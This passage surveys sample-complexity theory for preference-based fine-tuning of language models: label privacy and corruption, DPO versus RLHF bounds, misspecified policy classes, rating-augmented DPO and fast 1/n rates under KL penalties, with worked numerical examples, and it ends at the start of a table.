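Annotators who want to hide their true preferences can flip each label at random before anyone sees it. With a privacy parameter $p$, where smaller values mean more privacy, the true label survives with probability $e^p/(1+e^p)$. The average of the labels, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, then shrinks by a factor of $c=(e^p+1)/(e^p-1)$. Multiplying the labels by $c$ corrects the average but also enlarges the noise. *SquareχPO*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, applies this correction to χPO and replaces its log loss with the squared error of the predicted win probabilities, which a few bad labels cannot make arbitrarily large. The $1/\sqrt n$ term in its bound grows by a factor of $c$. At $p=1$, 73% of labels survive, $c$ is 2.2 and the same guarantee requires 4.7 times as much data. At $p=0.1$, it requires 400 times as much.

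Corrupted labels are worse because more data may not help. If a share $q$ of labels comes from an unknown source, the bound of Zhou and colleagues gains a term proportional to $\sqrt q$ that does not shrink with $n$. Corruption after the privacy step raises this term to $\sqrt{qc}$, since the correction for privacy noise also magnifies the bad labels. The term also includes the factors for coverage and reward range. With 1% corrupted labels, $R=1$, $V=2$ and a coverage coefficient of 4, it is about 3, which is larger than any possible suboptimality. Random flips with a known probability are much less harmful, because the learner can correct for them as it does for privacy noise. If 10% of labels flip, $c$ is 1.25 and the same guarantee requires 56% more data. The longer version of the paper, *SquareχPO* (2025), also gives an algorithm for central privacy, in which a trusted party sees the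 labels and the privacy guarantee applies only to the trained model.

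## How do the bounds for DPO and RLHF compare?

RLHF and DPO are both designed to find the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. With unlimited data and models that can represent any reward or policy, they produce the same policy. In practice, the data and the models are both limited, and these limits affect the two methods differently.

### Linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika and colleagues compare the methods in a simplified setting. The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is linear in $d_R$ features. Policies are log-linear, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\langle\theta,\psi(x,y)\rangle}$ for a vector $\psi$ of $d_P$ features. Optimisation is exact, so the only sources of error are the data and the KL penalty. Leaving out constants, logarithms and small regularisation terms, the suboptimality in plain reward is

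$$\text{RLHF: }\;D+\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\;D+\Lambda_P\,\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The term $D$ is the price of training for the penalised objective and then measuring plain reward. It is at most

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi^{\text{opt}}$ always gives the best response. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and reference probability 0.001, all others have reward 0, and $\beta=0.1$. Even with unlimited data, the penalised optimum loses 0.043, and the bound on $D$ is 0.048. More comparisons do not reduce this loss, but a smaller $\beta$ does.

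The table shows the remaining terms for $d_R=d_P=4{,}096$ and $\beta=0.1$, with $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ set to 1.

| $n$ | RLHF: $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | DPO: $d_P/(\beta n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 409,600 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.0041 |

RLHF has the smaller bound until $n$ reaches $d_P^2/(\beta^2d_R)$. If the policy had four times as many features as the reward, this threshold would rise from 409,600 to about 6.6 million comparisons.

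DPO's faster rate requires a fixed $\beta$, in which case $D$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Lowering $\beta$ reduces $D$ but increases DPO's other term. The best compromise is $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes that term of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ too. RLHF's data term does not contain $\beta$, so $\beta$ can be taken to zero. After tuning, both bounds fall as $1/\sqrt n$ and differ mainly in the number of features. The DPO theorem also assumes that the policy features can express every linear reward, so $d_P$ cannot be smaller than $d_R$ unless some reward features are redundant. Tuned DPO therefore never has a better rate than tuned RLHF in this setting.

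The factors $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ also depend on the dimension. Ignoring regularisation, each is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the matrix of feature differences. Since the features have length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most $4/d$, so $\Lambda$ is at least $\sqrt d/2$. With 4,096 features, this lower bound is 32, and the RLHF term falls below 1, the largest possible suboptimality, only after about 4.2 million comparisons.

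Nika and colleagues state both data terms as matching upper and lower bounds, but for a fixed $\beta$ they cannot both be tight. Suppose the reward and the policy use the same features and the caps on the weights do not bind. DPO's implicit reward gap is then $\beta\langle\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}},z\rangle$, where $z$ is the feature difference. This makes the DPO loss identical to the reward model's log loss with weights $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$, so the two methods return the same policy from the same data. The DPO bound therefore applies to RLHF too, and $\sqrt{d/n}$ can be the right order only when $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ or smaller. DPO's apparent advantage in the last two rows of the table comes from how the bounds were proved. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also note that the two methods have the same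 sample complexity when they share features in this way.

If gradient descent replaces exact optimisation, each bound gains a term that shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. Reducing this term by a factor of $e$ takes about $n$ steps for the reward model and $n/\beta$ for DPO. With $n=100{,}000$ comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, the reward model needs about 100,000 steps and DPO about a million, each using the whole dataset. Training runs are normally much shorter, so these upper bounds are a poor guide to how quickly either method converges in practice.

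### When the true reward is not linear

When the best linear reward is off by up to $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, RLHF's bound grows by the constant $2\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. DPO's bound grows only by the smaller of that constant and a term of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy under the penalised objective. Nika and colleagues conclude that setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ makes DPO's extra error vanish as $n$ grows, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

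That condition is hard to meet because $\pi^*$ changes with $\beta$. Suppose some response has a reward 1 below the best, and every log-linear policy gives it probability at least $p$. As $\beta$ falls, the probability of that response under $\pi^*$ becomes exponentially small, and the KL divergence grows at least as fast as $p/\beta$. Multiplying by $\beta$ leaves an error of at least $p$. The extra term is the penalised suboptimality of $\pi_{\theta^*}$, so it vanishes only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies. DPO has the better guarantee when the policy class is good and the reward class is not. Both results for non-linear rewards are upper bounds, so they do not show that RLHF must do worse.

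Shi and colleagues work out the same trade-off for general model classes. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and they measure the KL-penalised objective, which removes $D$ from the comparison.

| | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods find the optimal policy | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse |
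| **Reward class does not** | DPO finds the optimal policy; RLHF may do worse | Either may do better |

For every "may do worse" there is an example in which the method does strictly worse, even with unlimited data. When the policy class is too small, collecting new comparisons during training (online DPO) does not always help. When the reward and policy classes are both too small but every reward function corresponds to exactly one policy, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

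Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the restricted policy and online DPO with the restricted reward model, as predicted. With both restrictions, RLHF did worse. The models are small by current standards, and freezing layers limits what training can reach as well as what the model can represent.

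### How DPO can reverse a preference

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO makes the policy worse than the reference. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it picks each response a third of the time.

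DPO's implicit reward gap is $\beta\theta$ between A and C and $-\beta\theta$ between B and C. The true gaps are 1 and 2, so no $\theta$ fits both. If nearly all comparisons pair A with C, DPO's loss is lowest at $\beta\theta\approx1$. At $\beta=1$, the policy then gives A 67% of the time and B, the best response, only 9%. Its average reward is 1.85, compared with 2 for the reference policy. With an accurate reward model and the same policy class, RLHF would yield $\theta\approx-1$. That policy would give B about two thirds of the time and have an average reward of 2.42.

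DPO would also have moved towards B if annotators had compared all three pairs equally often. The reversal begins once comparisons of A with C make up about 65% of the data, if the rest is split evenly between the other two pairs. In general, DPO minimises a sum of KL divergences between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. These weights affect the limit only when the policy class cannot represent the true gaps, in which case they determine how the error is distributed across the pairs.

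Better coverage would not solve this problem, because the reference policy already gives every response a probability of 1/3. More data would not solve it either. A finite-sample bound would correctly show that DPO's loss approaches the lowest loss in the class, but the bad policy is the one with that loss.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward. These numbers may vary only in directions that do not change the best policy in the class. In the example, they can shift the rewards of A and B by the same amount. Since $(1,2,0)$ equals $(-0.5,0.5,0)$ plus $(1.5,1.5,0)$, the model can fit every comparison with $\beta\theta=-0.5$, whatever the mix of pairs. This value is the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large, which is the regime the general theory covers.

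The theory assumes unlimited data and gives no rate in $n$. It also assumes many more possible responses than parameters, so the extra numbers can vary in many ways. The practical version has only two extra numbers per comparison. If a language model has more parameters than the total number of extra numbers, and the gradients for the training responses are linearly independent, a strict version of the constraint would force all the extra numbers to zero. The algorithm uses a soft penalty instead, so the theorem does not fully explain its results. After training on UltraFeedback with this algorithm, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% before training.

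### What a separate reward model can add

A reward model is fitted to the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about the true reward than they do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) nevertheless argues that fitting one first can reduce the amount of data needed. Its hypothesis, as Shi and colleagues summarise it, is that judging a response may be simpler than producing one. If a small reward class contains the true reward, RLHF only has to consider the policies that are optimal for some reward in that class. The saving depends on this assumption about the reward class, and RLHF can do worse than DPO if it is false.

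In text generation, policies may be harder to learn than reward models. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, so its target depends on both the reward and the reference policy's behavior. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

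They construct an example in which this difference affects the rate. A response consists of two tokens. The reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token, plus one feature of the pair. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. The optimal policy cannot, because the value of the first token also includes an average over possible second tokens, which can depend on all $d$ features. Even if both methods already know the weights for the second token, the squared errors of the reward gaps are

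$$\text{RLHF}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO}\;\gtrsim\;\frac dn .$$

The RLHF bound is an upper bound for the practical sparse estimator of Yao and colleagues, and the DPO bound is a lower bound. Together they prove an advantage for RLHF only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$. With $d=4{,}096$, $k=64$ and all constants equal to 1, this threshold is about 31,500 comparisons. At 10,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.23 for RLHF and 0.41 for DPO. Above the threshold, the upper bound for RLHF exceeds the lower bound for DPO, so the bounds don't show which method is better. If the data also meet the further condition that gives sparse estimation a rate of $k\log d/n$, the reward model would keep roughly an eightfold advantage at every sample size.

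The corresponding result for policies is weaker. RLHF's suboptimality is at most of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ and DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. If these factors and the constants are set to 1, RLHF's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound only for fewer than about 8,100 comparisons, where RLHF's bound is still above 0.5. So the theorem shows that a gap can exist, but not that it is large at useful levels of accuracy. In experiments with GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data became scarcer.

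### A disputed condition for equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods can differ even without such limits on the models. Their condition concerns the reference policy. For every pair in the data, with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, they require

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;>\;-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

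If it fails, the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective still gives the rejected response more often than the preferred one. For example, let the reference policy give $y_w$ 1% of the time and $y_l$ 99%, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of $y_w$ by $e^2$, which raises its probability only to 7%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO then optimise different objectives, but this does not follow if labels come from the Bradley-Terry model and any policy is allowed. With enough labels, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the true gap, which in the example happens at the same 7%. The condition correctly identifies when the KL penalty leaves a preference reversed, but the reversal affects both methods.

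Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, changes the objective so that the policy favours the preferred response in every training pair. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model trained this way won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way. The finite-sample analysis for a variant of the method assumes that the observed win rate of every pair is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its true value. This would be reasonable if annotators labelled each pair many times. But with one label per pair, the observed win rate is always 0 or 1, however many pairs the dataset contains.

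### Preferences that fit no reward

The results so far assume that some reward function explains the preferences. No reward function can do this if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, because the three reward gaps around the cycle must add up to zero.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this observation into a measure of misspecification. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the true log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. For three responses to the same prompt, the curl is

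$$f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1),$$

and the triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average of its square over randomly drawn prompts and triples. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

Preferences can have a consistent order and still have positive triangle-curl. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the curl for this triangle is 1. If they instead prefer C to A 73% of the time, the preferences form a cycle and the curl is 3.

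Wills and colleagues prove that the best score-based model has an excess log loss of at most $\mathcal I/24$, plus the error from a limited score class. For the cycle, with three equally likely responses, $\mathcal I$ is 2 and the bound is 0.083. The best model predicts a tie for every pair and has an excess loss of 0.074, close to the bound. A larger network would not reduce this loss. The reward model in RLHF has the same minimum excess loss because it also predicts preferences from differences of scores, so this kind of misspecification gives neither method an advantage.

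A lower bound proportional to $\mathcal I$ also holds if win rates stay away from 0 and 1 and the scores are clipped to between $-B$ and $B$. At $B=5$, its constant is at most about $3\times10^{-10}$, compared with $1/24$ in the upper bound. The lower bound therefore proves that the error cannot disappear, but it is too small to give a useful estimate of the error's size.

For networks with scores clipped in this way, the finite-sample theorem bounds the excess log loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

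$$\text{approximation error}+\frac{\mathcal I}{24}+8\,\mathfrak R_n+2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

As the network grows, the approximation error shrinks, but the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ of the score class can increase. Wills and colleagues do not choose a network size to balance the two, so the theorem does not yet give a complete rate in $n$. The bound on the approximation error also falls very slowly in high dimensions. If the ideal score is as smooth as the theorem allows, making the product of depth and width a million times larger reduces this bound by only about 1.3% when the input has 4,096 dimensions, compared with more than 99% when it has ten.

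### From log loss to accuracy

A low log loss matters only if it leads to better decisions. Wills and colleagues measure contextual preference accuracy, which is how often training moves the policy in the right direction on a pair of responses. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other than it was under the reference policy, and as half correct if their relative likelihood stays the same. High accuracy does not guarantee good text, because both responses may become less likely while a third becomes more likely.

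A calibration inequality connects the two measures:

$$\text{loss of accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\times\text{excess log loss}} .$$

The derivation starts with one pair that has true win rate $p$ and predicted win rate $q$. The prediction loses accuracy only if $p$ and $q$ are on opposite sides of $1/2$ or $q = 1/2$, and the loss is then at most $2|p-q|$. The excess log loss on the pair is the KL divergence between the two win rates, which is at least $2(p-q)^2$ by Pinsker's inequality. Combining these bounds gives the result for one pair, and Jensen's inequality extends it to the average over pairs.

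The square root turns a $1/\sqrt n$ bound on the loss into an $n^{-1/4}$ bound on accuracy. Halving the accuracy bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four. Take $B=5$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. The last term of the finite-sample theorem, which covers only the confidence level, is

$$2\log(1+e^{10})\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{200{,}000}}\approx0.086 .$$

Even if every other term were zero, the upper bound on accuracy loss would be $\sqrt{2\times0.086}\approx0.41$. If the majority preference on every pair has a win rate of 73%, the best possible accuracy is 0.73, and the untrained reference policy, which scores 0.5, loses only 0.23. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 470 million comparisons.

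The slow rate comes from nearly tied pairs, where a small error in $q$ can change the decision. If one response in every pair won at least 70% of the time, each wrong decision would add substantially to the excess log loss. The accuracy loss would then be at most about 4.9 times the excess log loss, which restores the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. At $n=100{,}000$ this bound is no better than the general one, but at 10 million it is 0.04 instead of 0.13.

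### Adding ratings to comparisons

Some datasets record how much better the preferred response is. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated the responses. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose several ways to use the difference between two ratings. One of them, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(g)+\frac{(\hat g-g)^2}{2V},$$

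where $g$ is DPO's implicit reward gap, $\hat g$ is the rating gap and $V$ is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. Accurate ratings have a small $V$ and therefore receive more weight.

The benefit is greatest for large gaps, which comparisons measure poorly but ratings can still tell apart. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the bound for ML-RDPO is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,\min\{e^{R}R^2,\;R^2+V\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

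where $C^{\max}$ is the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class. At $R=4$ and $V=1$, ratings reduce the factor inside the minimum from about 870 to 17, so the same guarantee needs about 51 times fewer comparisons. The dependence on $n$ does not change. The theorem assumes that rating gaps are correct on average, with Gaussian noise that is independent of the preference label. That independence fails if the ratings themselves determine which response is labelled as preferred.

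A related method, RDPO, makes no such assumption about noise. It subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss, and its bound depends on the smaller of DPO's squared error and the mean squared error of the rating gaps. Poor ratings therefore worsen the guarantee by at most a constant if the user gives them the right weight, but that weight depends on both errors, which are unknown. When Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of up to 30% of training pairs, RDPO deteriorated quickly with a high weight on ratings and hardly at all with a lower one.

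Viano and colleagues prove only upper bounds, for both the new methods and DPO, so the 51-fold saving is a difference between guarantees and may not reflect actual performance. In their experiments, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons across 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and two benchmarks. ML-RDPO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model when only half of the training pairs had ratings.

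## When can the error fall as fast as 1/n?

Most of the policy bounds so far fall as $1/\sqrt n$. The exception is the data term in the DPO bound, which is of order $d/(\beta n)$ when $\beta$ is fixed. This faster rate comes from the KL penalty rather than from DPO, and other methods that optimise the penalised objective can also reach it.

### How the penalty squares the error

The penalised suboptimality of any policy $\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$ into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves $\mathbb E_x[\beta\log Z(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, where the first term is the same for every policy.

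Now suppose that training finds the optimal policy $\hat\pi$ for a fitted reward $\hat r=r+e$, where $e$ is the error. Consider the policies

$$\pi_s(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,e(x,y)/\beta},\qquad 0\le s\le 1,$$

which lead from $\pi^*$ at $s=0$ to $\hat\pi$ at $s=1$. The second derivative of the log of their normalising factor is the variance of $e$ under $\pi_s$, divided by $\beta^2$. Integrating by parts then gives

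$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_s}(e)\,ds\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\max_{s}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[e^2],$$

with the variance taken for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The squared reward error falls as $1/n$, so this bound does too.

The penalised objective is curved at its maximum, so a small step away lowers it by an amount proportional to the square of the step. For example, take two responses that are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta=0.1$. An error of 0.02 in their estimated gap raises the probability of one response from 50% to 55% and lowers the objective by 0.0005. Halving the error cuts this loss to a quarter. Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the higher estimate. If the true gap is just below 0.02, the same error can then make the policy choose the worse response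 and lose almost 0.02 in reward.

Older proofs miss the faster rate because they bound the reward error at $\pi^*$ and at $\hat\pi$ separately, and each is of order $1/\sqrt n$. But when the reward error is small compared with $\beta$, the two policies are so close that these errors nearly cancel.

### Two rates that cross at $\epsilon=\beta$

In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao and colleagues proved the inequality above without the factor of one half and used it to obtain the fast rate for RLHF. They also state a lower bound, for numerical ratings as well as for comparisons. With $N$ the covering number of the reward class, every method needs at least a constant times

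$$\log N\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon},\;\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right\}$$

examples on some problem to reach a penalised suboptimality of $\epsilon$. The two expressions are equal at $\epsilon=\beta$. Below that point the first is smaller, so the fast rate only helps a learner whose target error is smaller than the penalty weight.

Suppose $\log N=100$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, and ignore constants. The fast rate then requires $100/(0.1\times0.01)=100{,}000$ examples, while the ordinary rate requires $100/0.01^2=1{,}000{,}000$. The fast rate reduces the number of examples by a factor of $\beta/\epsilon$, which is 10 here. At $\epsilon=0.001$ the factor is 100, and the number falls from 100 million to 1 million. The lower-bound theorem covers only $\epsilon$ below $1/256$ and $\beta$ below $1/4$, so it applies at $\epsilon=0.001$ but not at $\epsilon=0.01$.

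These figures do not account for coverage. The inequality requires accurate rewards on responses that the policies $\pi_s$ give, but the reference policy may rarely produce those responses. Zhao and colleagues address this by collecting the data in two stages.

In the first stage, the learner collects labels for responses from the reference policy until the fitted reward is within $\beta$ of the true reward on every response. This takes of order $D^2\log N/\beta^2$ examples. The coverage coefficient $D^2$ is the largest possible ratio of the squared error on one response to the mean squared error on reference responses. The learner then computes an intermediate policy, which is optimal for the fitted reward. Any reward within $\beta$ of the true one differs from the fitted reward by at most $2\beta$, so its optimal policy makes no response more than $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as the intermediate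 policy does.

In the second stage, the learner collects new responses from the intermediate policy, has them labelled and refits the reward to all the data. Since the intermediate policy covers every remaining candidate up to a constant factor, this stage needs only about $\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$ examples. The total is of order

$$\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}+\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\right)\log N,$$

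multiplied by $e^B$ for comparisons, where $B$ is the reward cap. Coverage adds to the sample size instead of multiplying it. With $D^2=100$ in the example at $\epsilon=0.01$, the first stage takes 1 million examples and the second 100,000. Using reference responses alone would take 10 million.

The first stage still dominates the total until $\epsilon$ falls below $\beta/D^2$, which is 0.001 here. It also relies on a reward class in which the reward of one response gives information about the rewards of others. If every response had its own unrelated reward, $D^2$ would be at least one over the probability of the rarest response, which is extremely large for free text.

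### Optimism, pessimism and the worst policy on the path

A learner can also control which of the policies $\pi_s$ has the largest average squared error. The derivative of $\mathbb E_{\pi_s}[e^2]$ with respect to $s$ is the covariance of $e^2$ and $e$ under $\pi_s$, divided by $\beta$. If the fitted reward is never too low, $e$ is non-negative and $e^2$ rises with it, so the covariance is at least zero and the average is largest at $s=1$, the learner's own policy. If the fitted reward is never too high, the covariance is at most zero and the average is largest at the optimal policy.

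An online learner gathers data with its own policy, so it benefits from overestimating rewards. In the KL-UCB algorithm from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward and plays the policy that is optimal for these increased rewards. The proof sums the squared bonuses instead of the bonuses themselves. In the earlier example with one feature, the uncertainty in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. Over 10,000 rounds, the uncertainties sum to 199, while their squares sum to 9.8, or 98 after division by $\beta=0.1$. Over a million rounds, the uncertainties sum to about 2,000, and the sum of squares divided by $\beta$ is about 144.

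The regret bound is of order $d_{\mathcal R}\log(NT/\delta)/\beta$. The eluder dimension $d_{\mathcal R}$ measures how unpredictable the rewards of new responses can remain after the learner has seen earlier ones. The average shortfall per round falls as $1/T$ up to logarithms, which corresponds to a sample complexity of $1/\epsilon$. When the learner makes $H$ decisions in sequence, such as one per token, the bound gains a factor of $H^2$. The theorems assume a numerical reward in every round, but according to the paper, they should also extend to comparisons.

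For $K$ unrelated responses, the eluder dimension grows as $K\log T$, so the "logarithmic" bound contains more than one logarithm. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study this case with a single prompt in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. When $\beta$ is above $\sqrt{K/T}$, they prove an upper bound of order $K\log^2T/\beta$ and a lower bound of order $K\log T/\beta$, so at least one factor of $\log T$ is unavoidable. When $\beta$ is smaller, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as without a penalty.

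The fast upper bound, $K\log^2T/\beta$, can take many rounds to drop below the general bound, $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. With ten responses, $\beta=0.1$ and all constants equal to 1, it takes about 3.4 million rounds.

With a fixed dataset, underestimating rewards is the better choice, because the data then only have to cover the optimal policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use this to prove a $1/\epsilon$ sample complexity under single-policy coverage, for numerical rewards and for comparisons. Their lower bound is of order

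$$C\log N\cdot\min\left\{\frac1{\beta\epsilon},\frac1{\epsilon^2}\right\},$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on any response. Coverage therefore multiplies the sample size when the learner cannot collect a second batch. *Sharp Analysis* made its cost additive by letting an improved policy choose new responses.

The upper bound uses a different coverage coefficient, so the two do not match in general. For finite lists of prompts and responses, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close the gap up to logarithms. With $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ responses and $m=|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|C$, the best possible error is of order

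$$\frac{m}{\beta n}\;\text{ if }\beta\ge\sqrt{m/n},\qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\text{ if }\beta\le\sqrt{m/n}.$$

For 1,000 prompts, ten responses, $C=4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the fast rate begins at 4 million examples, where both expressions equal 0.1. At 40 million, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.032.

The factor $|\mathcal A|$ appears next to $C$ because ties can improve the coverage of the penalised optimum without making the problem easier. Suppose the reference policy gives 12 responses equally often and four of them tie for best. A policy that always gives one of the four has a ratio of 12. The penalised optimum spreads its probability over all four, so its ratio is at most 3, but the learner still has to find the good responses.

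The fast rate does not seem to depend on the direction of the KL divergence. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a $1/\epsilon$ rate for a penalty that averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over responses from the reference policy, again with data that cover only one good policy.

### Greedy sampling

Practitioners usually fit a reward model and optimise against it without a bonus or an explicit pessimistic correction. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this approach also has a fast rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any candidate reward gives each response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy $\pi_s$ up to that factor, whether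 the fitted rewards are too high or too low.

The cost is an exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the sufficient sample size is

$$n=\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

For $\log(N/\delta)=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the theorem gives a sample size of 1.2 million comparisons at $\beta=1$ and about $8\times10^{14}$ at $\beta=0.1$. It therefore provides no usable guarantee at $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments.

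The exponential factor also makes this result consistent with the example of Huang and colleagues, in which DPO fails because it relies on the reward of a response that no annotator has seen. The failure occurs when $\beta$ is below $1/(2\log n)$, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is at least $n^2$ and the greedy bound therefore exceeds any possible loss. If $\beta$ is fixed, this threshold falls below it once $n$ is large enough, and the example no longer applies.

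Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that fit no reward function. The goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against the strongest opponent, with a KL penalty for both. The rate is still $1/\epsilon$, but at $\beta=1$ the factor multiplying $\log(N/\delta)/\epsilon$ rises from about 120 to about 95,000. In their online simulations with six responses and $\beta=1$, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with bonuses. This supports the theorem where its exponential factor is small, but the simulations did not test smaller values of $\beta$, where the factor is large.

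### What the penalty costs in true reward

The fast rate applies to the penalised objective, whose optimum can still fall short of the best plain reward. With a strong penalty, even the untrained reference policy is nearly optimal on this objective. If two equally likely responses have rewards 1 and 0 and $\beta=10$, the reference policy has a penalised suboptimality of 0.0125, although it loses 0.5 in plain reward. Ji and colleagues likewise note that their online algorithm's logarithmic regret under the penalty need not mean optimal ordinary regret.

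As in the bounds for DPO and RLHF, training for the penalised objective costs at most $\beta M$ in plain reward, where $M=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\pi^{\text{opt}}$ maximises plain reward. The learned policy's penalised suboptimality adds at most $V/(\beta n)$, where $V$ stands for the size of the reward class, coverage and constants, so

$$J_0(\pi^{\text{opt}})-J_0(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\beta M+\frac{V}{\beta n}.$$

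If $V$ does not depend on $\beta$, setting the derivative $M-V/(\beta^2n)$ to zero gives

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{V}{Mn}},\qquad\qquad \text{bound}=2\sqrt{\frac{MV}{n}}.$$

The error again falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, as it did for DPO with a tuned $\beta$. The best $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps the learner near the point where the fast and slow rates cross. Greedy sampling makes the tradeoff worse, because $V$ grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls.

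The table uses $V=100$ and a best response with reference probability 0.001, so $M=\log 1000\approx6.9$.

| $n$ | Best $\beta$ | Bound at best $\beta$ | Bound at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
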